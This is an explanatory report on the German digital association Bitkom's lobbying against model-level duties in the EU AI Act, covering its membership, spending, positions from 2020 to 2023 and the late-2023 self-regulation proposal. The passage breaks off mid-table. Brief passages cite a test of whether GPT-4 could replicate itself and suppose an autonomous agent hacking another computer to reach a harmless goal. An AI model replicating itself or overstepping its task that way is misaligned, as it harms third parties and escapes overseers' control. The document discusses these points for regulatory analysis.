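# Bitkom's lobbying on the EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose AI

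## What Bitkom is and what the AI Act says about general-purpose AI

Bitkom is the trade association of Germany's digital industry. It is a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*) based in Berlin, and its more than 2,200 member companies include software firms, telephone operators, hardware makers and online platforms. The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Most of the Act is risk-based, meaning that duties depend on how dangerous a particular use of AI is, and they are heaviest for high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or in medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Bitkom has lobbied on the Act since 2021, arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying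 models.

### Organisation and members

Bitkom's president is Ralf Wintergerst, who heads the security-technology company Giesecke+Devrient. He and the vice-presidents come from member companies. A salaried management team under the chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, does the daily work. One of its members, Susanne Dehmel, speaks for Bitkom on AI and is the first lobbyist listed in Bitkom's entry in the federal lobby register, *Bitkom e.V* (2026). Organisations that lobby the German parliament (the Bundestag) or the federal government disclose their people, money and aims in this public register.

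The president and vice-presidents also belong to a presidium of up to 16 people. According to Bitkom's *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025), the association's first transparency report, the presidium appoints the management, sets up and dissolves working groups, and makes the final decision on important questions.

Bitkom (2023) reported in an October position paper that 82 percent of its more than 2,200 member companies had their headquarters in Germany, 8 percent elsewhere in the EU, 7 percent in the United States and 3 percent in other regions. The members included "almost all global players". The proportions had barely changed by the end of 2024, when Bitkom counted 2,286 member companies, with 82.7 percent headquartered in Germany and 6.3 percent, or about 144, in the United States. By April 2026 the total had passed 2,300, according to *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* by the Bitkom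 employee Zensus (2026). A foreign company can become a full member if it has a seat or permanent establishment in Germany and earns substantial revenue of its own from digital technology.

### Money, people and channels

Bitkom declared in the Lobbyregister that it spent between €5.15 million and €5.16 million on lobbying in 2025 and employed the equivalent of 24.32 full-time staff for it. In 2022 it spent just over €4.56 million, about 11 percent less than in 2025, according to an older version of the entry (*Bitkom e.V*, 2024). In 2024 it spent just over €4.98 million and employed the equivalent of 25.27 full-time staff (*Bitkom e.V*, 2025). Its lobbying spending in 2025 equalled about a third of the €15.8 million that members paid in fees.

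These sums cover everything Bitkom lobbies on. The 2026 entry lists 222 projects, from 6G mobile networks to the annual tax law, but doesn't break down the spending by subject, so nobody can tell from it how much Bitkom spent on the AI Act. The register concerns lobbying in Berlin. Bitkom has a separate entry in the EU Transparency Register (number 5351830264-31), but its transparency report gives no figure for spending or staff in Brussels.

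The same German entry lists 256 people who lobby for Bitkom, ten times the number of full-time posts. Many of them, including Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German model developer Aleph Alpha, work for member companies. When the government planned to make organisations register "persons" rather than only "employees", Bitkom (2023) objected that they would also have to record volunteers.

A Bitkom position normally begins in one of more than 100 working groups and committees. Every member may send representatives, and some 17,000 experts from the industry take part. The working group on AI was responsible for the October 2023 paper. The groups look for consensus first and vote if they cannot find it, under thresholds that Bitkom sets out in its transparency report:

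- If fewer than 10 percent of those voting object, the proposal passes and Bitkom makes no mention of the minority view.
- If between 10 and 33 percent object, the proposal passes and a footnote points to the minority view.
- If more than 33 percent object, the proposal fails. The presidium can then settle the matter.

The only footnote in the October 2023 paper on general-purpose AI explains an example about skin colour. If the same thresholds already applied in 2023, either nobody in the group objected or fewer than a tenth of the voters did, and an outsider cannot tell which.

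Once Bitkom has a position, its staff and members take it to politicians and the press. In 2024 they had 50 contacts with federal ministers, EU commissioners and people of similar rank, and 869 conversations one level down, with members of parliaments, state secretaries and heads of ministry departments. They also spoke at 29 hearings. Bitkom signs joint letters with other associations, and in 2024 it issued 301 press releases and held 33 press conferences. Most of the press conferences presented surveys of companies or the public, which Bitkom counts among the tools of its political work. *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026), a typical Bitkom survey published in March, found that 41 percent of German companies with 20 or more employees used AI, up from 17 percent a year earlier.

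Three register entries show how this works for the AI Act. The first concerns the national law Germany needed to apply the Act, above all to name the supervisory authorities. On 24 March 2024 Bitkom sent a 12-page paper on it to the Chancellery and the ministries for justice, digital affairs and the economy. In the entry, *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (Lobbyregister, 2026), Bitkom asks for a law that is friendly to innovation and does not duplicate existing rules for particular sectors. It also asks Germany not to use the available scope to intervene in the market.

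The second entry, the Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung des AI Acts auf EU-Ebene* (2026), covers EU-level guidance and standards for applying the Act. Bitkom first filed the entry in October 2024 and describes in it working with federal politicians on the code of practice for GPAI models, guidelines for interpreting the Act and standards for high-risk systems. Working with German politicians makes sense because the German government has a say in EU decisions.

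The third, the Lobbyregister's *Anpassung des AI Acts* (2026), is about changing the Act itself. On 17 June 2025 Bitkom sent a 19-page paper on simplifying the law to the parliamentary groups and members of the Bundestag. In the entry, Bitkom describes its aim in one sentence.

Such detail exists only since June 2024, when lobbyists first had to file the content of their work. Bitkom's entry grew from six pages in May 2024 to 148 in June 2026. Lobbyists still do not have to publish every meeting, as heise online's *Lobbying* points out. The register is therefore of little help for 2021 to 2023, when the EU negotiated the Act, and the evidence for those years is mostly what Bitkom itself chose to publish.

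### Whom Bitkom speaks for

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI model or system and places it on the market, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own work. Several other companies may come between the developer of a large model and the final deployer, each building on the previous one's product. This sequence is called the value chain, and Bitkom has members all along it. In mid-2025 its presidium included the head of Microsoft's German subsidiary, Andrulis of Aleph Alpha, a board member of the software company SAP, and an executive of the engineering company Bosch.

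Bitkom's members all gain from simpler rules and less paperwork, but their interests can also conflict. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model needs to know how that model behaves. The more the law requires of the model's developer, the less the company has to find out or negotiate for itself, but the developer benefits from having fewer duties. So when Bitkom takes a position on who should carry which duty, it is choosing between members, or at least finding a compromise among them.

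Bitkom answers that it represents the common interests of the German digital economy, not those of individual companies. Each full member has one vote regardless of its size or fee, and with so many members no single company can make the association dependent on it. The American companies do hold only a small minority of the votes.

Bitkom's membership fees depend on a member's sales and number of employees in the previous year, according to its *Calculation Sheet*. The hundred largest payers, about 4 percent of the membership, pay almost half of all fees. A startup pays €100 a year under a special offer. If all of the roughly 750 startup members paid that rate, they would contribute €75,000 in total, about half a percent of the fee income for 2024.

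Bitkom does not disclose in its transparency report who the hundred are. In its 2023 statement on the lobby register, Bitkom called the publication of membership fees disproportionate and warned that it could expose business secrets. It argued that a public list of members should be enough to judge how broad an association's base is. Such a list does show breadth, but neither it nor the 82 percent figure shows what share of the fees the large American companies pay, or whose employees write the first draft of a paper on AI models. None of this shows that American developers steer Bitkom's AI policy, and a German company may have its own reasons to oppose rules for models.

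Critics of technology lobbying have mostly targeted the industry as a whole. The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* cites an estimate by LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, and its Brussels counterpart Corporate Europe Observatory that the digital sector's yearly lobbying budget in Brussels is €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20*, which draws on the EU register, places Bitkom in the network of associations around the twenty companies it covers. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, by LobbyControl's Duffy (2026), presents a newer investigation by the two groups that accuses Big Tech of campaigning against European data protection with support from Germany and Ireland. These criticisms concern the industry's influence and its conduct on data protection, and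 do not measure what Bitkom did on the AI Act. Bitkom has generally responded to doubts about lobbying with disclosure. When it published its transparency report in July 2025, Bitkom (2025) described itself as the first large business association to do so and said that the report went well beyond what the law required.

### The Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposes EU laws such as the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council (the governments of the member states) each adopt a position on the proposal, and the three institutions then negotiate the final version in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission's original proposal for the Act did not explicitly mention general-purpose AI (GPAI), as Bitkom noted in October 2023. The Council added rules for GPAI systems, meaning usable applications with many possible purposes. Parliament preferred to regulate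 "foundation models", its term for broadly trained models that serve as a base for many applications.

| Date | Step | Consequence for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | No explicit rules; a recital asks suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with other companies where appropriate |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts its position | Duties for GPAI systems that may end up in high-risk uses, unless the provider excludes such uses |
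| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Duties for providers of foundation models, whatever the use |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal | Duties for all GPAI models and extra ones for the most capable |
| March to May 2024 | Parliament and then the Council adopt the Act | The text becomes final and enters into force on 1 August |
| 2 August 2025 | The GPAI chapter begins to apply | Providers of new models must comply |
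| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |

Bitkom's paper dates the Council's position to November 2022, a few weeks before ministers formally adopted it.

### The final rules for general-purpose models

Article 3 of the Act defines a GPAI model by what it can do. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, such a model shows significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. Developers typically train it on a large amount of data without a specific task in view. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A GPAI system is an application that is built on a GPAI model and can itself serve many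 purposes. For example, a chatbot is a GPAI system, and the language model inside it is a GPAI model. The final duties apply to the model, even if nobody has yet decided what to use it for. If a company builds the model into a high-risk system, that system must also meet the rules for high-risk systems.

Article 53 sets four duties for every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. And it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. Providers of models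 under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and architecture and the model poses no systemic risk. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

Systemic risk is the Act's category for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, and that could spread along the value chain. Article 51 applies this category to models with "high-impact capabilities". Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. These are elementary calculations, such as multiplying two numbers. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it on other grounds, such as the number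 of users.

A provider can rebut this presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

Providers in that category have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models.

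The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what an adequate risk assessment looks like. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that spell out the duties. Independent experts wrote the first, the Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that signs can show compliance by adhering to the code, with less administrative work and more legal certainty than by other methods. Microsoft and Aleph Alpha, which both had people on Bitkom's presidium in 2025, have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate by other adequate means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. A provider that signs nothing still has to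 obey Articles 53 and 55, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaches them up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

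## Bitkom's case for regulating uses and not models

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to a model whatever anyone later does with it. Bitkom argued against duties of that kind throughout the negotiations. In its October 2023 paper, Bitkom gave the fullest version of the argument, which goes as follows:

1. AI causes harm when somebody uses it for something. A language model sitting on a server has not turned down a job applicant or missed a tumour.
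2. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know what its customers, and their customers, will use it for.
3. Nobody can assess a risk properly without knowing the purpose, so the developer would do it worse than the company that builds the application.
4. The company that builds or runs the application should therefore carry the duties to assess and reduce risk. The model's developer should give that company the documentation and instructions it needs.

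Bitkom illustrated the third step with two products that use the same foundation model. One detects skin cancer, and the other screens job applicants. The cancer detector has to take skin colour into account, because it strongly affects the risk of the disease, but the screening tool must ignore it. Only the companies that build the products can say which behaviour is right. If the law required the model's developer to remove bias before it knew about either product, making the model insensitive to skin colour would worsen the cancer detector, and leaving the model alone might let the screening tool discriminate.

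The example shows that a developer can't decide in advance whether sensitivity to skin colour is a fault. But the developer can measure how the model responds to skin colour and how accurate it is on images of darker and lighter skin. Both product companies would want those results, and they might not be able to see the training data that would explain them. The example is therefore a much stronger argument against a general duty to mitigate bias than against a duty to test for it and report the findings.

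Other business groups reasoned the same way. BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, objected in November 2022 that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

### How the position developed, 2020 to 2023

Bitkom favoured regulating uses of AI even before the Act was proposed. In its comments on the Commission's White Paper on AI, Bitkom (2020) wanted no dedicated AI directive beyond some fundamental principles, only rules for particular sectors or topics where a need emerged. After the Commission proposed a general law, Bitkom (2021) welcomed its risk-based approach in a four-page paper that August. In one sentence on what later became the main dispute, Bitkom asked policymakers to think further about the limits of product-safety rules for "stand-alone and foundational AI-systems", but it neither defined such systems nor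 suggested a rule for them.

In January 2022, Bitkom (2022) welcomed the first mention of general-purpose AI systems in a Council draft, where they appeared in Article 52a. It asked for a clearer account of who does what, arguing that the Act's roles of provider and user did not capture the real value chain. It also proposed that the Act define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

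By December 2022 the Council had settled on Articles 4a to 4c, which put duties on the providers of GPAI systems. Article 4b covered any such system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Its provider would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, such as those on risk management, training data and human oversight, and the Commission would later decide how they applied. The provider would also have to give other companies the information they needed to build high-risk systems. Under Article 4a, these duties applied even if the provider supplied only a pre-trained model, though Article 4c contained an opt-out.

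On the day the Council adopted this text, Bitkom (2022) said in a press statement by Dehmel that many questions about general-purpose AI remained open and that the focus should be on cooperation between everyone involved in developing a system. Eight days later, in its *Comment on the Council’s General Approach* (2022), Bitkom opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act at all, arguing that this undermined the risk-based approach. It also objected that the Commission, and not the legislators, would decide the actual requirements. It still edited the three articles line by line, saying it was constructive to improve the text even though it disagreed with its logic. Bitkom's edits would place each requirement on whoever could best control the risk and let companies arrange this by contract.

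Bitkom returned to outright opposition in March 2023, in a joint letter with Numeum, its French counterpart. Bitkom and Numeum's *Progress on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) states, "A risk only arises in a specific use case." The two associations also opposed adding generative AI to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, but accepted that developers owe their customers information.

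Article 28b of Parliament's June 2023 position contained a long list of duties for providers of foundation models. Bitkom responded in July with *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a 27-page paper in which it called it "extremely costly and sometimes impossible" for these providers to anticipate and continuously analyse the risks. It proposed deleting all but a few of the duties. The table sets out its answers. The wording of the duties follows the draft by Parliament's committees, which Catelijne Muller of the AI policy organisation ALLAI reproduced for a Bundestag hearing in May 2023 (Muller (2023), in *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*).

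| Duty in Article 28b | Bitkom's answer in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | Delete |
| Check data sources for suitability and bias, and mitigate bias | Delete the mitigation of bias |
| Reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them | Delete the evaluation system |
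| Reduce the use of energy and resources | Delete |
| Write technical documentation and instructions for companies downstream | Keep and strengthen, with protection for trade secrets |
| Run a quality management system | Keep, also with protection for trade secrets |
| Register the model in an EU database | No specific answer |
| For generative AI: safeguards against illegal content | Delete |
| For generative AI: publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Unfeasible; deal with copyright in other laws |

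Bitkom also asked for an exemption for foundation models that a company uses only internally.

In October Bitkom rejected Parliament's approach as a whole and offered to work from the Council's instead, provided the law defined general-purpose AI as "a directly usable AI application" with generally applicable functions. This definition would have undone the Council's Article 4a, under which a pre-trained model counted as a GPAI system. A chatbot would have been covered, but a developer that supplied only the model inside it would have had no duties as a GPAI provider. Bitkom said its aim was to avoid regulation at the level of the model. The following month Germany, France and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models in place of detailed statutory duties.

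Bitkom and Numeum's second joint letter, *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotiations* (October 2023), is less consistent. The associations argued that it was far too early for specific rules on foundation models and rejected any requirements on such models "per se". Yet they also supported having "only higher-risk models in scope", which makes little sense if a model has no risk of its own.

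Throughout these papers Bitkom maintained that risk comes from use, and from late 2022 it consistently accepted that developers must inform their customers. Its main concession was to stop insisting that the Act exclude general-purpose AI, but it conceded this only for applications, not for models. By October its proposals no longer included the quality management system it had accepted in July.

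### The opt-out

Under the Council's Article 4c, a provider would have been exempt from Article 4b, including its duty to inform other companies, if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions or other accompanying information. The provider would have had to act in good faith and take measures against misuse that it detected. It could not have relied on the exclusion if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

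Bitkom backed the opt-out in December 2022 and again in October 2023. Its 2022 edits would have made the opt-out easier to use. A provider would have had to exclude only "reasonably foreseeable" high-risk uses, and would have lost the exemption if it promoted its system for such uses. This condition was apparently meant to replace the Council's broader test of whether the provider had reason to expect misuse. If a customer broke the terms, the provider might respond by sending a notice, although an authority could require it to cut the customer off where this was technically possible.

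Bitkom wanted a second route, in which a provider could give a particular customer written permission for a high-risk use. The customer would have to agree in writing to take over the provider's duties, and the provider would then have to give that customer all the essential information.

A ten-person firm might want to build a tool that sorts job applications using a large developer's model. If the developer's instructions rule out use in hiring, the firm must find another model or break the terms. If the developer grants permission under Bitkom's second route, the firm takes on the developer's duties, including those concerning training data that the firm did not collect and may never see. A developer that excluded every high-risk use would have no duties under Article 4b, however many people used its model.

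There is a reasonable case for such a rule. A developer that doesn't want to serve recruiters or hospitals should perhaps not have to meet the standards for them, and a written agreement at least makes clear who is responsible. But the edit about "reasonably foreseeable" uses is hard to reconcile with the rest of Bitkom's argument, because a developer that can foresee certain high-risk uses well enough to exclude them can also foresee them well enough to assess them.

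In April 2023, AI researchers and policy experts attacked the opt-out in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). They called it a dangerous loophole that would leave all responsibility with companies that lack the resources and access to deal with the risks. They compared the disclaimer to privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people what happens to their data. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed the brief, according to the AI Now Institute, whose directors helped write it.

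### The case for duties on the model

Parliament agreed with much of Bitkom's premise. In recital 58a, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles, the European Parliament wrote that deployers are best placed to understand how a high-risk system will be used, and can spot risks that the developer did not foresee. But it wanted the deployer's duties to complement the developer's, not replace them. Its reasons, given in recital 60g, were that foundation models are complex and have unexpected effects, and that the companies building on them have no control over their development and little power against their developers. Parliament added that the new duties did not amount to treating every foundation model as high-risk.

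Muller challenged the claim that developers cannot foresee uses. EU product-safety law commonly uses the concept of "reasonably foreseeable use", and Muller thought it fair to ask the developer of such an influential product to try to foresee its uses. It is easy to predict, for example, that companies will use a language model to sort job applications. Muller also reviewed the requirements for high-risk systems and found that only a few would be difficult in theory for a developer that did not know the use, and that only the developer could meet some of the requirements. The assessment was preliminary and left open whether anyone could meet the requirements in practice.

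Gebru and colleagues pointed to harms that a model brings to every product built on it. For example, models had reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. The group argued that such harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself". "Only" is too strong, since a company using the model can filter what its product shows to users. But it usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and every company that uses the same model has to filter out the same fault.

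Bitkom and its opponents came closest to agreeing about the burden on small companies. Muller warned that weaker duties for developers would leave smaller firms with requirements that might be too heavy or even technically impossible to meet, and would concentrate innovation among the developers. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) contains the same warning about concentration. Bitkom shared at least the worry about the requirements. It wrote in its July 2023 paper that the burden "must not be shifted on deployers", who had neither the data nor the know-how to meet the requirements and needed insight into the models and means of controlling them.

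Bitkom's remedy was cooperation and documentation, but documentation is only as good as the testing behind it. Bitkom wanted to keep the duty to write instructions and delete the duty to evaluate the model, so a developer could have complied without finding out how its model performed on darker skin. A customer can ask for such results in a contract, but the ten-person firm has little power to insist. Parliament noted in recital 60a that small firms often have to take or leave the terms they are offered, and it wanted unfair terms imposed in this way not to bind them.

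DIHK (2023), the umbrella organisation of Germany's 79 chambers of industry and commerce, took a more moderate position than Bitkom. It speaks for several million companies, from kiosks to listed corporations, most of which would use AI models without developing them. In November 2023 it accepted most of Bitkom's objections to Article 28b, agreeing that Parliament's duties on risk, data, performance and energy were unrealistic and that no developer could be expected to foresee every risk to health, democracy or the environment. It also welcomed the opt-out. But it still wanted the law to impose binding transparency duties for foundation models, and did not think a voluntary international code could replace them. It argued that small and medium-sized firms must be able to rely on what providers tell them.

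### Which harms depend on use

*Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert 2023), a policy brief for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, sorts the risks of general-purpose models into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. Bitkom's argument is strongest for unreliability. A false statement that would hardly matter in a poem may kill someone if it appears in a patient's file. The developer can estimate how often the model makes things up, but only the hospital knows what an error would lead to and whether a doctor will check the output.

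Bitkom's argument is harder to apply to misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023) called for the law to cover systems that can act, for example by creating dangerous chemicals. A person who wants to make a poison does not carry out a risk assessment or sign a contract accepting the provider's duties. Bitkom's edits to Article 4c treated misuse as a customer's breach of the terms, which the provider could act on once it knew. That may be too late if a single attempt can cause severe harm.

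Bitkom's own definition of risk, which includes both the probability and the severity of harm, shows why. Probability depends heavily on who uses a model and for what. Severity also depends on what the model can do, since a model that can't help design a poison doesn't add to that danger, whoever uses it. And when millions of people have access to a model, its developer can estimate that somebody will misuse it without knowing who.

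Models' unexpected abilities can be used to argue both for and against regulating the models themselves. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to process ordinary language, surprised its developers by learning to write simple computer programs. Bitkom could cite this as proof that developers cannot foresee what their models will do. The Council's presidency drew the opposite lesson in its compromise draft of 28 November 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). It argued that the most capable models may raise systemic risks because nobody may know or understand their outputs at release, and it defined systemic risk by reference to "high-impact capabilities".

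Bitkom had a point in doubting that anyone could measure such risks in 2023. Parliament admitted in recital 60h that methods for outside audits were still under development, and Gebru and colleagues found no stable standard for evaluating models. Some testing was already possible, though. Muller told the Bundestag that OpenAI had examined whether GPT-4 could replicate itself without human help, and that in preliminary experiments it could not.

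Systems that act on their own pose a problem for Bitkom's first step. Muller described AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two applications built on GPT-4 that take a single goal from a person and then set and carry out their own tasks, such as searching the internet or opening an online account. If a company gave such a system a harmless goal and the system broke into someone else's computer to achieve it, an assessment of the intended use would miss that danger unless it also covered what the underlying model could do and tended to do. In 2025 Bitkom itself moved partly in this direction by proposing that the EU assess models by their capabilities.

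## Bitkom and the German government's stance in late 2023

By autumn 2023 the German government was arguing, much as Bitkom did, that the AI Act should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. In November it joined France and Italy in proposing codes of conduct for foundation models instead of statutory duties. Bitkom backed the proposal. In December the trilogue negotiators rejected the proposal's main points but kept a role for codes.

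### From August to the joint paper

Germany had voted for the Council's position in December 2022, adding a statement that the text still needed work. On 25 August 2023 the Bundesregierung (2023), Germany's federal government, told members of parliament from the Left Party that it did not consider foundation models high-risk systems. A model on its own lacks the specific purpose that could put it on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The government said the Council's rules for GPAI systems dealt with the risks of making such models available, but that it was still reviewing the matter.

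On 9 October Chancellor Olaf Scholz and President Emmanuel Macron began a two-day summit. In a press statement that day, *AI Act* (2023), Bitkom's president Ralf Wintergerst asked Germany and France to act together in the trilogue. He opposed separate rules for foundation models, especially any that would make their providers liable for applications that others build on them.

In its October position paper, Bitkom welcomed a statement by the German government and a non-paper (an informal document for negotiations) from France, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland. According to Bitkom, the aim of both was to focus on general-purpose AI and remove foundation models from the Act.

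Spain then held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states. Before the trilogue of 24 October, it suggested three tiers of rules, with transparency requirements for all foundation models and additional requirements for "very capable" models, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that, after the meeting, a deal on tiers seemed likely.

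The day after the trilogue, the German government answered questions from the AfD in its *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*. It wanted regulation to start primarily with the application, because inherent risks materialise only there. But it welcomed transparency about training data in principle, provided that companies could reasonably comply and keep legitimate secrets. Bitkom disagreed on transparency, having maintained in its November paper, *Position on the AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on requirements referring to copyright* (2023), that copyright provisions did not belong in the Act at all, though it also prepared a fallback position.

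On 18 November, Germany, France and Italy circulated their joint non-paper. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn that made a compromise on tiers less likely. Parliament still wanted rules for foundation models in the law itself.

### What the three governments proposed

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments of Italy, France and Germany distinguished between models and GPAI systems. In their view, the Act could regulate the systems. For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and any two-tier approach, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". These codes could follow principles the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process on AI.

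The mandatory part was the model card, a document that explains how a model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. Developers would have to write one for each foundation model and make it available. The governments gave examples of what a card might contain:

- the number of parameters
- the intended use and potential limitations
- the results of studies on bias
- red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to assess its security

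In July, Bitkom had asked for Parliament's proposed requirement to evaluate models to be deleted. By backing the joint plan, it accepted that developers might have to report the results of such evaluations, at least under a code.

Under the governments' proposal, an AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report breaches to this body, which should make suspected violations public. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could set up a sanctions system after an impact assessment. The governments did not say how long the observation period would last.

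The plan covered both small and large providers. An earlier idea was to bind only the major providers, mostly American, but according to The Decoder, the three governments worried that this could reduce trust in smaller European providers.

The German Economy Ministry under Robert Habeck and the Ministry of Digital Affairs under Volker Wissing backed the paper, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Wissing said that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" to compete at the top level in AI. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the Economy Ministry, presented the proposal as a balance between opportunities and risks. An opposition motion in the Bundestag, however, complained that the Justice and Economy ministries officially shared the lead on the Act while the digital ministry negotiated in Brussels.

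### Bitkom's two statements

Bitkom responded on 23 November, amid discussion of a possible delay to the Act. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Wintergerst argued that thoroughness mattered more than speed, citing the legal uncertainty that remained five years after the EU's data protection law took effect. He called the tiered regulation of models an *Irrweg* (a wrong turn) because it was based on a model's size, which he said did not indicate its possible risks. He also repeated that providers cannot foresee the effects of what others build on their models. Bitkom therefore supported the three governments' proposal, which he described as "regulated self-regulation".

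Wintergerst was right that a model's size is a poor guide to its effects in a particular use. A small model used in hiring, for example, can do more harm than a large one used to write birthday poems. But the top tier was meant to capture highly capable models, and size or computing power was only a rough way to find them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the tier covered models whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art and might not yet be fully understood. On 27 November, six other industry associations made a more careful objection in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). They said the criteria for "highly capable" models were not clearly linked to risk, and that any technical measure should rest on the scientific consensus.

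Bitkom's second statement came on 5 December, the day before the final trilogue began. In Bitkom's *Europe on the brink of setting a decisive course for artificial intelligence* (2023), Wintergerst gave two reasons against strict rules for models in the law: providers cannot anticipate the many uses, and the technology changes so fast that fixed rules would soon be obsolete. He then answered the charge that the three governments wanted no regulation:

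> "binding self-regulation does not mean that there are no rules"

Under Bitkom's proposal, companies, research institutions, developers, associations and civil society would work out the requirements for self-regulation together. These could be "very specific" and include technical documentation, ethical principles or safety standards. Bitkom mentioned neither a supervisor nor sanctions. The German version, Bitkom's *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), uses the word *Sicherheitsstandards*, which can mean safety or security standards. It also says self-regulation should contain as many of the requirements as possible, while the English version says "the necessary requirements".

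This was a change from October, when Bitkom had wanted to keep foundation models out of the Act and had said they could not be meaningfully regulated in advance. It still opposed detailed statutory duties, but it accepted that there should be rules for models. Of its two reasons, the speed of change better supports a code, since experts can revise a code without reopening the law. The other reason is weaker, because if a developer can't assess risks without knowing the use, it can't do so under a code either.

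### Objections to self-regulation

Much of the criticism concerned enforcement. An article in Verfassungsblog (2023) dismissed the plan as lofty ethical principles with no external check and no way to punish those who ignored them. That overstates the case, because the governments envisaged a body that could check model cards, and possible sanctions later, though both depended on further decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Miles Apart* (2023) compared several European and American proposals and found that the joint paper had the fewest provisions on foundation models and general-purpose AI, fewer even than a recent White House executive order. Bitkom's reply that a code would contain rules did not address who would enforce them.

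The German AI Association (2023) took up another objection, from companies that build on other people's models, although it agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications. The association (KI Bundesverband) represents more than 400 AI companies, many of them small. It warned on 30 November that without sufficient documentation, companies using a model for high-risk purposes would face costly compliance work and an unmanageable liability risk, so fewer would adopt the technology. Large developers might also gain market power, because they could afford to promise customers protection against legal claims.

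Bitkom therefore wanted the minimum requirements listed and the developers subject to them clearly defined. It also wanted documentation for downstream companies, but in its October statement it had treated liability as a danger to model developers, and in its later two statements it did not discuss what would happen to those developers' customers.

Supporters and opponents of lighter rules disagreed about which developers would benefit. Supporters said that strict rules would hurt young European companies most. DigitalEurope, a European industry association, asked lawmakers not to "regulate them out of existence before they get a chance to scale", according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doubted that these companies would become serious competitors. He told Corporate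 Europe Observatory that European companies were far more likely to build applications on American models, in which case lighter rules for models would mainly help American companies. Tiers would have partly met the supporters' concern by placing the heaviest duties on the largest developers, but the three governments and Bitkom opposed them.

### The December deal compared with Bitkom's demands

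The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December after about 36 hours of talks. The table compares Bitkom's requests between July and December with the final Act.

| Issue | What Bitkom wanted | Final Act | Result for Bitkom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on models | None in the law; from November, a code instead | Duties for every GPAI model, whatever its use | Refused |
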